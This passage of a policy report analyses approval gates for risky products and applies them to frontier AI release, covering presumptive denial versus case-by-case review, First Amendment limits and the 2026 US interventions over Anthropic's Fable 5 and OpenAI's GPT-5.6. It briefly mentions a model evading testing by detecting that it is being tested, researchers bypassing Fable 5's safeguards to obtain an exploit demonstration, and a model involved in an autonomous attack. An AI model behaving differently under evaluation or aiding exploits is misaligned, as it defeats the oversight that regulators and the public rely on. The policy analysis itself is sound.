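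Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes another rule, announced in November, that limits the work of the NRC's independent committee of safety experts to novel designs and other significant safety issues.

#### Restoring balance or weakening safety?

Supporters of reform say the old NRC was too slow even by its own standards. Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* reports that commissioners' votes since 2019 took 270 days on average, although internal procedures allowed 18 to 60. Stein also argues that the NRC was never free of politics, since presidents choose the commissioners and Congress controls much of what they do. Stein thinks the important protections are inside the agency, where staff, commissioners and the expert committee each review an application. The November rule reduces one of those protections.

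Critics worry most about commissioners' job security. In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners. A year later the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may remove the heads of most such agencies at will. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi 2026), a summary of a private discussion, reports two former officials' concerns. One said that Hanson's removal had a chilling effect throughout the agency. The other thought that if today's decisions caused a safety problem years later, the people responsible would have left government and would not have to answer for it.

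Both concerns fit the earlier formula for a reviewer's threshold, (b + c) / (h + b). As an invented example, suppose a commissioner expects blame of 100 for approving a dangerous reactor (h), complaints of 2 for refusing a safe one (b), and paperwork of 1 for any refusal (c). The commissioner would refuse a reactor if the chance that it was dangerous was above about 3 percent. If the risk of dismissal raises b to 10, and the expectation of leaving before any accident cuts h to 50, the threshold rises to about 18 percent. A change in job security could therefore move the effective threshold without any change in the safety rules.

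There is direct evidence of pressure on the NRC. David Wright, then its chairman, confirmed to Congress that representatives of the administration's cost-cutting team had used the phrase "rubber-stamp" in a meeting with senior staff, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators fear dismissal if they slow Trump nuclear power plans*. Wright testified that he had pushed back and said that safety would not be compromised. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) calls routine approval the "path of least resistance" for an overworked agency, though it does not consider an accident inevitable.

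The approvals so far don't settle the dispute. A regulator could issue the same permits faster because it had stopped wasting years on trivial risks, which needn't reduce safety, or because it had stopped asking hard questions. Better evidence would be what reviewers asked companies to change, and whether an application as thin as Oklo's would still fail.

### Features of the three gates

| | Methyl bromide exemptions | FCA crypto registration | NRC reactor licensing |
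|---|---|---|---|
| Total cap that shrinks | In practice: members set national totals each year, and these fell | No | No |
| Published criteria | Yes | Yes, but detailed feedback came late | Yes, though mostly written for older designs |
| Expiry of every permission | After the year or years it covers | No fixed term, but firms need a new authorization in 2027 | Operating licenses last up to 40 years, with renewals of up to 20 |
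| Substitutes for the applicant | Usually | Few, apart from moving abroad | Other kinds of power plant |
| Collective decision | All treaty members | One agency | Up to five commissioners |
| Political cover for refusal | Strong, from the treaty and its experts | Mixed: fear of crime, but also a wish to attract firms | Strong at first, weaker since 2025 |

In all three cases, the criteria were published and refusal had at least some political cover. A group makes the decisions at two of the gates, and at two of them most applicants had a substitute. The methyl bromide gate was the only one that combined short permissions with a falling total, and the only one that clearly became stricter over time.

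None of these features is enough to keep a gate strict. REACH uses published criteria and time-limited permissions but has rarely led to a refusal, and European governments kept renewing short emergency authorizations for banned pesticides.

One difference between those pesticides and methyl bromide may be who hears the complaints. A national government that refuses an emergency authorization has to face its own farmers. When the Montreal Protocol's members cut an American exemption, most of them didn't have to answer to strawberry growers in Florida or California, so b in the formula was small for most of the people deciding. The US government did have to answer to those growers, but it could blame the treaty.

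This explanation is plausible but unproven. Any three gates picked because they stayed strict will have something in common, even if it had nothing to do with their strictness. The gates also differ in many ways that the table leaves out, such as how visible the harm is and how rich the applicants are. A better test would follow one gate before and after a single feature changed. The NRC has lost much of its political cover since 2025, but its deadlines, fees and expert reviews changed at almost the same time, so even a clear rise in risky approvals would be hard to attribute to any one change.

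## Presumptive denial and case-by-case review compared

The choice between a presumption of denial and case-by-case review matters only when the evidence about a model is inconclusive. Under either rule, officials can approve a model that tests clearly show is safe and refuse one that tests clearly show is dangerous.

Suppose developers apply to release 100 frontier models, 95 safe and 5 dangerous. Testing correctly identifies 60 percent of each group and is inconclusive for the rest. Reviewers approve 57 safe models and refuse 3 dangerous ones, which leaves 38 safe models and 2 dangerous ones undecided. Developers can release all 40 if the default is approval but must wait if it is denial.

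Default denial therefore prevents 2 dangerous releases and causes 38 needless delays. It is the better rule if one dangerous release would harm society more than 19 needless delays would.

Better testing doesn't change that ratio if it helps equally with dangerous and safe models. If tests settled 90 percent of cases, an average of 0.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones would remain undecided, which is still 19 safe models for each dangerous one. The default would matter less, but the better default would be the same. The ratio depends mainly on how common dangerous models are. It would be 99 to 1 if 1 model in 100 were dangerous, and 4 to 1 if 20 in 100 were.

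The ratio also falls if dangerous models are harder to identify than safe ones. If tests identified only 20 percent of the dangerous models, 4 would remain undecided, and the break-even point would drop to 9.5 delays. But neither default helps when tests wrongly clear a dangerous model, for example because the model detects that it is being tested.

Case-by-case review has no stated default, so reviewers supply their own. In the example, each of the 40 undecided models has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. A reviewer with the incentives described earlier, who refuses a model only if that chance is above 47 percent, would approve them all. Case-by-case review then works like default approval, although reviewers who fear blame as much as FDA reviewers do could turn it into default denial.

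A presumption of denial can also drift. Suppose reviewers can't tell which of the undecided models are safe and grant exceptions in 70 percent of those cases. Default denial then stops only 0.6 dangerous releases on average and still delays 11.4 safe ones. The ratio is still 19, because the exceptions reduce both numbers by the same proportion. But exceptions take time to obtain, and if getting one sets back the developer of a safe model a tenth as much as a full delay would, the break-even point rises to about 23. The weakened gate may also reassure legislators who think officials are refusing nearly everyone.

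### Withdrawals, defensive uses and foreign models

The figure of 19 assumes that officials can't undo a release. But a developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, and a regulator could order it to. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA's power to remove a drug from the market makes its approvals reversible in practice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026) that government should similarly be able to have dangerous AI releases "blocked or reversed."

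If withdrawal prevented 80 percent of the damage, a dangerous release would do only a fifth as much harm. Denial would then be the better default only if the release, without withdrawal, would do more harm than 95 needless delays. Withdrawal depends on someone noticing the problem in time, and if that happens in only half of cases, the threshold falls to about 32. For a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make it work, the threshold stays at 19 because nobody can recall the copies.

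Delay can also do harm. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* lists faster medical diagnosis and better hospital cybersecurity among the benefits a review would postpone. If these losses doubled the total loss from a delay, the break-even point would double to 38. A gate could avoid some of the loss by giving hospitals and software companies access during the review, and even the article's critic of licensing considers early access for cybersecurity defenders reasonable.

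A gate at release also lengthens the period when only the developer has access to the model. A critic quoted by Encode, an AI policy group, objects that independent experts can't study the model during this period. The objection is weaker if the gate requires the developer to give outside experts access.

Refusal achieves less if the same capability reaches the public anyway. Castro argues in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that people could download open-weight models from abroad while American companies waited for permission. If that happened in half of cases, the break-even point would again be 38. The problem is worse for smaller countries. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that very strict rules in the United Kingdom could deny people there the benefits of AI without much reducing the global risk.

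But strict rules don't always drive an industry away. European drug regulation was once looser than American, and Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe moved toward the American standard. Drug companies presumably wanted access to the American market, as many AI developers would. The comparison is weaker for open-weight models, which can cross a border without anyone's permission. Even then, if a foreign copy arrives six months after a refusal, software companies have had six months to repair the flaws that the model could exploit.

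| Assumption | Denial is better if a dangerous release costs more than |
|---|---|
| Original example | 19 delays |
| Withdrawal always prevents 80 percent of the harm | 95 |
| Withdrawal does so only half the time | 32 |
| Postponed defensive uses double the cost of delay | 38 |
| Half of refused capabilities reach the public anyway | 38 |
| The previous three assumptions together | 127 |
| Original example, but each delay costs a third as much | 6 |

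Suppose a needless delay costs developers and users $200 million. Denial is then better if a dangerous release has an expected cost above $3.8 billion in the original example, or above about $25 billion with the three assumptions together. A model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion, so denial is better in the original example but not with the three assumptions. People who agree about how dangerous a model is could therefore still disagree about the default if they disagree about withdrawal or foreign competition.

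### Who has to produce the evidence

The example so far assumes that testing is equally good under both defaults. Supporters of presumptive denial can reply that it improves testing, because when the evidence on a model is inconclusive, its developer has to produce more or keep waiting. Under default approval, the same developer gains nothing by running another test.

Suppose developers test until 80 percent of cases are settled under default denial, but only 60 percent under default approval. Default denial then delays 19 safe models instead of 38, and still prevents the 2 dangerous releases that default approval would allow. It breaks even if preventing one dangerous release is worth 9.5 delays, down from 19.

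The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, centers its case on information in *FDA for AI 10 Key Insights* (2024). It sees the FDA as a system for producing information as well as safe drugs, and argues that AI urgently needs such a system because outsiders know little about how companies develop their models, or even about the models' specific benefits.

Applicants' evidence has weaknesses because they choose which tests to run and when to stop. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group, raises a deeper objection in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*. Developers have full access to their models and still can't eliminate hallucinations (confident false statements), so it is unclear how officials could certify a model as safe. The institute concludes that certification would provide at most "a false sense of security."

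This objection applies to any gate, but it is most serious for presumptive denial. If no test could show that a model is safe enough, the presumption would become a ban. The rule therefore has to require something a developer can demonstrate, such as that a model can't carry out a particular kind of cyberattack, or that its safeguards withstand skilled testers for a set number of hours.

A presumption of denial also protects officials who refuse, because they can point to the rule, while a colleague who wants to approve has to explain why. Export officials had this protection and still approved many sales to companies under a presumption of denial, partly through milder policies for particular products. The presumption helps officials who want to refuse, but it doesn't make their superiors want refusals.

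The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's proposal, which would let the government block a model that fails its tests, with one from OpenAI that would not give the evaluator this power. In the example, an evaluator without a veto could identify the 3 clearly dangerous models but would have to rely on their developers, or on some other law, to stop them.

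### Delay, incumbents and political leverage

The most common objection to presumptive denial is that it would slow innovation. Castro points out that developers often produce new models within months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft. A review that long would make a model obsolete before its release.

How long a review takes depends on its design, though, and a model needs no flight tests or factory inspections. Belfield argues that developers already plan and assess risks before a large training run, so sharing that work with the government would add little to it. This argument is more convincing if officials only receive the assessment than if they must approve it, since approval can involve long rounds of questions.

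A trusted approval gate might even help the industry. The AI Now Institute (2024) credits the FDA with turning American medicine from a market of "snake oil salesmen" into one that attracts patients from abroad. If businesses hesitate to buy AI systems because they can't judge the risks, approval could increase sales. But the FDA took decades to earn its reputation, and a new AI regulator would start without one.

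Approval costs may also protect established companies. The American Enterprise Institute argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could absorb them more easily than a start-up. When Amodei called for the government to have the power to block models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

How serious this is depends on which models need approval. A review that costs $5 million adds 1 percent to the price of a $500 million training run but 50 percent to a $10 million one. A gate that covers only the largest models would spare most start-ups. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests covering models that use at least a tenth as much computing power as the largest model at the time. That cutoff would rise as the largest models grew, but it would miss small models that become dangerous through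 more efficient methods.

Political leverage is harder to prevent through better design. The James Madison Institute, a free-market research group, warns that if the government can block a developer's revenue, officials can demand concessions, which may begin as reasonable safety measures and end as control over what models can say. For example, Castro says the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War would have gone differently if the government could easily have held up the company's products.

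A government without a formal gate can also put pressure on developers. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) describes how the White House set up a supposedly voluntary testing program, then imposed export controls when Anthropic expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't enforce the ban and shut the models down. It got the controls lifted only after private negotiations.

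Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes drug-style approval but concedes that a system set up by Congress would at least require public reasons and a chance to appeal, which weakens the argument from political leverage. The best protection against such leverage is probably a narrow legal test with written reasons, whichever default the law sets. Open case-by-case review may even give politicians more leverage than a presumption of denial, because it lets officials justify almost any decision.

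### Free speech and the burden of proof

American constitutional law might not allow a simple presumption of denial. A prior restraint is a government restriction on speech before it is published, and courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. Castro compares AI models to software and publishing, and argues that the law should punish harmful uses instead of requiring permission beforehand.

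The leading case on licensing speech is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A man showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theater without submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland agreed that it would have licensed the film but convicted him anyway. The Court reversed the conviction and held that a state may require films to pass a censor only with three safeguards:

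- The censor has the burden of proving that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it.
- The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

The justices worried that a censor, whose "business is to censor," would care less about free speech than a court would. Their worry was supported by the board's record in court, where Maryland's Court of Appeals had overturned its disapproval in every reported case. The board refused too often, and applicants had to sue to reverse its refusals.

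A presumption of denial normally does the opposite of what *Freedman* requires, because it puts the burden of proof on the applicant and lets a refusal stand until the applicant wins an appeal. If releasing a model is protected speech, courts would probably strike down such a rule. A developer might not have to apply before challenging it, since the theater owner in *Freedman* had not applied.

#### Is a model speech?

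*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights, because engineers write and discuss algorithms, whereas nobody reads the billions of weights, which are instructions to a machine. The text a model produces is probably protected as its user's speech. Mark and Scher, who work at AI safety organizations and favor restricting dangerous models, acknowledge the counterargument that a language model's function is itself expressive.

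A recent ruling partly supports their view of weights. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about computer files for 3D-printing guns, the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive use. It upheld a lower court's dismissal of the case because the company had not explained enough about what its files expressed. The lower court had not reached the question of prior restraint.

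The ruling leaves developers plenty of room to argue that models are different from gun files. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) notes that the court also confirmed that code can be protected speech, depending on how expressive judges find it. A file for printing a pistol is easier to call purely functional than a model that writes essays. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers all "communicative computer code" or only code with further signs of expression.

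#### Could a license survive?

Mark and Scher think a licensing law could survive even if courts treat a model as speech. Courts allow licensing more readily than a direct ban on publication, which the government can justify only by showing "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They say a licensing law must set clear standards, require prompt decisions, provide access to the courts, and put the burden of justifying a refusal on the government.

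The last requirement is a problem for their proposal, because they also want developers to demonstrate safety before release. One way to avoid this is to persuade a court that the law is content-neutral, meaning that it regulates how people communicate and not what they say. The law would then need only a substantial connection to an important public interest, without the procedural safeguards.

But a test of whether a model explains how to make a biological weapon depends on the content of the model's output, so a court might require the law to be narrow and to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think a law on biological weapons could meet this standard, since the Supreme Court has upheld a ban on training terrorist groups without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They are less confident about a law aimed at the risk that humans lose control of AI, which some judges may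 find too abstract.

Like presumptive denial, vague case-by-case review would be vulnerable to legal challenge, because courts distrust licensing laws that leave officials unlimited discretion. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), even laws that only require companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and California is an early test case.

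Either kind of gate would probably also need an act of Congress. In a May 2026 Lawfare interview, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball discussed why the executive branch lacks clear authority to require approval before release. Mark and Scher agree that Congress would have to act, and they consider slow agency procedures a greater obstacle to AI licensing than the First Amendment.

### Judging each model on its facts

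The best argument for case-by-case review is that models and releases vary more than any rule can anticipate. A model that can find software flaws might be safe if only 50 hospitals can use it, but dangerous as a free download. Carpenter and Ezell note that critics have found existing legal definitions of risky models too broad in some respects and too narrow in others. A presumption of denial based on a poor definition would hold back many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

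Open review also lets officials weigh speculative dangers sensibly. Carpenter and Ezell warn that imagining a terrible outcome is not enough to justify the most restrictive response, since regulators must also consider how people would respond to the danger.

In the example, this flexibility is useful only if reviewers can learn something that the tests didn't settle. Suppose they correctly identify half of the undecided safe models and half of the undecided dangerous ones. They then approve 19 more safe models and refuse 1 more dangerous one. The default applies to only 20 models instead of 40, which halves both kinds of mistake.

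Presumptive denial still lets officials consider the facts of each application. Its supporters can therefore accept that facts vary, and their concern is how officials decide when a careful review leaves them in doubt. Under case-by-case review, repeated applications, negotiated conditions and comparisons with earlier approvals all tend to lead officials to approve when in doubt, and no written rule counters that tendency. Case-by-case review is easiest to defend where reviewers have independent evidence and find out about their mistakes, since both make doubt less common.

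### Presumptions with listed exceptions

A law can combine a presumption of denial with individual review by listing the only grounds on which officials may approve an undecided model. For a frontier model, the list might require the developer to show one of the following:

- An outside laboratory found that the model lacks the dangerous capability.
- Its safeguards withstood a fixed amount of attack by testers whom the developer did not choose.
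- Only vetted users will have access, and the developer can withdraw the model within hours.

Under presumptive denial, a rival's release, lost revenue or a promise of future safeguards would not be grounds for approval. Officials would still use judgment, but only to decide whether the applicant had met one of the listed conditions for an exception.

Suppose these grounds let through 60 percent of the undecided safe models and 10 percent of the undecided dangerous ones. The table compares this rule with the earlier ones.

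| Rule for the 40 undecided models | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe models delayed | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all | 0 | 0 | – |
| Deny all | 2 | 38 | 19 |
| Deny, with exceptions for a random 70 percent | 0.6 | 11.4 | 19 |
| Deny, with exceptions only on the listed grounds | 1.8 | 15.2 | 8.4 |

The listed grounds do better than random exceptions because they separate safe models from dangerous ones. Compared with denying all 40 models, using these grounds releases 0.2 more dangerous models but avoids delaying 22.8 safe ones. Denying everything is therefore better only if releasing a dangerous model does more harm than delaying 114 safe ones. If the harm is that severe, a short ban might be better than any list of grounds.

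The weakness of a list is that no one can foresee every good reason to approve. The rules can let the regulator add grounds, but only publicly and for all applicants, never in the middle of one developer's case. Otherwise officials could invent a new ground whenever an important company needed one.

Another possibility is to split the burden of proof. The government would first have to show that a model has a dangerous capability, and the developer would then have to show that its safeguards work. Models with no sign of danger would be released, which fits *Freedman* better than a presumption against every model. Courts might still object to the developer's share of the burden if they considered releasing a model protected speech.

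A time limit could make a refusal easier to defend in court. Officials could hold a model for, say, 60 days while they decide, and would then have to approve it or ask a judge to extend the hold. In *Freedman*, the Supreme Court pointed to a New York procedure against obscene books that provided a hearing within one day and a decision within two days of the hearing's end. Judges would need longer to understand evidence about an AI model, but the government, not the developer, would have to start the case.

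The default could also depend on whether anyone can undo the release. In the example, the option to withdraw a model raised the break-even point from 19 delays to between 32 and 95. If a dangerous release does as much harm as about 25 delays, the regulator should deny undecided models with open weights and approve those that a developer can withdraw. A developer could then start with a withdrawable release and use the results to support a later application for open weights. Those results would be weak evidence of what people might do once they could remove the safeguards, so the second application would need its own tests.

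Governments can phase in any of these rules. Belfield describes a path on which developers first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually need approval. Regulators would learn what good evidence looks like before they had to refuse anyone for lacking it, which would help them write a list of exceptions. Until approval is required, though, an inconclusive assessment would not stop a training run.

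## The gates that frontier AI models pass through today

No federal law requires an American company to get permission before it releases an AI model. But in June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to take two models offline and got OpenAI to delay the general release of its next model. Both interventions came within four weeks of an executive order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

### What the executive order set up

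On June 2, the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model."

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get it early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, so officials may have more than 30 days before the public gets the model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). President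 Trump pulled that draft hours before a signing ceremony in May, over concerns that it would slow American companies in their race with China.

Unlike the thresholds at other gates, the one in the order determines only which models officials examine. The FDA's threshold, for example, determines which drugs reviewers refuse. The order doesn't specify what officials should do if a covered model turns out to be dangerous. A developer that hears nothing for 30 days can go ahead, so the formal default is approval.

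The benchmark also measures only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not count as covered. Just Security defends the narrow focus because a model either exploits a given software flaw or doesn't, whereas experts still argue about how to test for help with biological weapons. Its main objection is that a voluntary review can't bind "the developer who would rather not be bound."

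The disclaimer in Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. One of those laws governs exports, and the Commerce Department used it ten days later.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

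Researchers at Amazon then found a way around those safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

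The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. These letters take little work to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary license applications (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says its letter gave no details of the security concern. At most gates a refusal takes more work than an approval, but here officials could stop a product used around the world without writing out their reasons or consulting other departments, so c in the earlier formula was close to zero.

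#### Whether using a model is an export

The letter's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other lets BIS require a license when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department applied the license requirement to foreigners everywhere, including those from allied countries, which the law firm calls unprecedented.

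Export law covers sending technology abroad or "releasing" it to a foreigner in the United States. A Fable 5 user types a request and gets an answer, but doesn't receive the model's weights or source code. BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the deemed-export rule excludes compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. This weakens an argument the government could make, that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. The article calls the department's position "novel and uncertain."

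A software company with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the question. Until one does, other developers have to assume that the department could send them the same letter.

#### How the models came back

On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organizations. The list had more than 100 members, all American companies or federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline.

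In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security problems and fix them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Officials will find these promises about future conduct hard to enforce now that the model is back in use. Anthropic also trained a new automated filter, which officials could check in advance. The filter blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time, by Anthropic's own figures, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

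The filter probably didn't make anyone much safer. Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anyone blocked by Fable 5 could have used one of those. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, and officials may have known things they didn't share. The Next Web mentions unconfirmed reports that officials feared a China-linked group would use the bypass to reach the abilities of Mythos. But Anthropic also says that the government's own testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong."

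The effective threshold may also have moved very quickly in this episode. On June 12, one narrow bypass was enough to take Fable 5 off the market. Anthropic objected that no developer can prevent every bypass, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. By June 30 the department had let the model return, although Anthropic still expected people to find more bypasses. Officials may have lowered their standard under pressure, or they may have corrected a hasty decision once they understood the evidence. The letter stated no standard, so outsiders have nothing to compare either decision with.

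### GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and released GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers on June 26.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over that group. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (OpenAI) says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had to clear customers first. If officials could reject customers, each one had to pass a small approval gate. Otherwise, OpenAI was only notifying the government.

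The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, then tested the model further. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer CAISI's questions and that the administration had given the company a "green light." The general release followed on July 9, after 13 days of limited access.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). He predicted that the next review would be "much smoother" because OpenAI now understood the process. The next approval would be faster if OpenAI had learned what officials worry about and dealt with it earlier, which could be good for safety. It would also be faster if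 OpenAI had learned whom to call and what to offer.

By early August, government employees could use GPT-5.6 too. Kelley (2026) notes in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that this came only weeks after one of the models was involved in an autonomous digital attack. The attack did not visibly slow the model's spread within the government. It does not prove that officials were wrong to clear the model, since a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, which a gate at release would not prevent.

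#### The prediction that the answer would always be no

In late June, the former White House adviser Dean Ball predicted in his Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done* that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had some kind of safety standard. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, reasoned that officials did not know what would make them comfortable with a model as capable as Mythos and, without a standard, would have no basis for approving a release.

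The prediction failed within about two weeks. The government cleared Fable 5 on June 30 and GPT-5.6 about a week later, but agencies did not finish the framework until August. Officials might have had an informal standard by then, in which case the prediction could still be right, but it would be almost impossible to test. Ball was right about the first response, since officials restricted both models before allowing them.

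Ball's essay also explains well why the restrictions did not last. Developers recover much of a model's enormous cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If that period is four months, 13 days of limited access use up about a tenth of it. Complaints about a refusal (b in the formula) were therefore likely to be loud and to come from some of the most valuable companies in the country. Officials who can't tell whether a model is safe may refuse at first because they fear blame, but they face growing pressure to find a reason to approve.

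Ball's complaint that nobody knew the requirements has aged better than the prediction.

### Is this licensing?

A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. But when the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports.

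Critics with very different politics think licensing now exists in practice. Ball called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, argued that the treatment of GPT-5.6 showed Anthropic was not a special case. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model. It objects to a president doing so in secret and without authority from Congress, because officials could then favor a friendly company or demand control over a model's output.

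Biber and Ruhl define a permit as permission to do something that a statute would otherwise prohibit. Fable 5 arguably needed one between June 12 and June 30, if export law covers access to a model. A 2026 letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, described the model's public distribution as subject to a license requirement. GPT-5.6 did not need such a permit, because no statute barred its release.

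A developer may care less about legal definitions than about what would happen if it refused. When the House committee asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler said that BIS has "tools at our disposal" for companies that don't follow the order's process. OpenAI had just seen the department use one of those tools on its main rival. A review under those conditions is not very voluntary, so it is fair to call it an approval gate, at least for American developers whose models draw officials' attention.

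An unofficial gate is worse than an official one in some ways. A developer that loses an export license can appeal, but Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. An unofficial gate also leaves no record of applications and refusals. If OpenAI had privately dropped a feature because an official disliked it, the public would have seen only an ordinary release.

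### The framework nobody outside has read

The agencies finished the framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. A White House official confirmed this to reporters but gave no details of the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House showed the framework to selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left out smaller companies and developers of open-source models, and that more than 25 groups from the left and right asked for the text in September. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

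Secrecy is partly justified, because a public benchmark would help developers train a model to score just below the threshold and might show attackers which weaknesses the government worries about most. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the procedure, including who decides, how long they have, and what happens to a model that fails. Start-ups can't prepare for the review now because only their larger rivals have read the rules.

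*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said that the framework does not apply to open-weight models. The case for review before release is strongest for these models because nobody can recall them. The exemption does less harm while open models remain behind the best closed ones, as they were in August. It would do more harm once an open model reached the level at which officials had held back Fable 5. A voluntary American framework would also have little influence over Chinese developers, who make many of the open models.

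### Releases since August

The table lists the two models from June and the main releases from August to early December.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Government review | Limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | Testing before launch; export controls June 12–30 | Offline for 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 (limited), July 9 (general) | Preview, then CAISI tests | Selected customers for 13 days |
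| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Voluntary; length unknown | Business customers first |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld by OpenAI | Unknown | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 | August to December | Unknown | Unknown |

The review of GPT-6 Astra is on record because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, referred to it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, and Compton (2026), in *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*, describe a staged release that began with business customers. Companies often stage releases for commercial reasons, so this does not show that officials asked for it.

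Anthropic promised in June to give the government early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Officials may have reviewed Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 under this promise, but the promise alone does not establish whether they did or how long any review lasted.

#### What the log can show about drift

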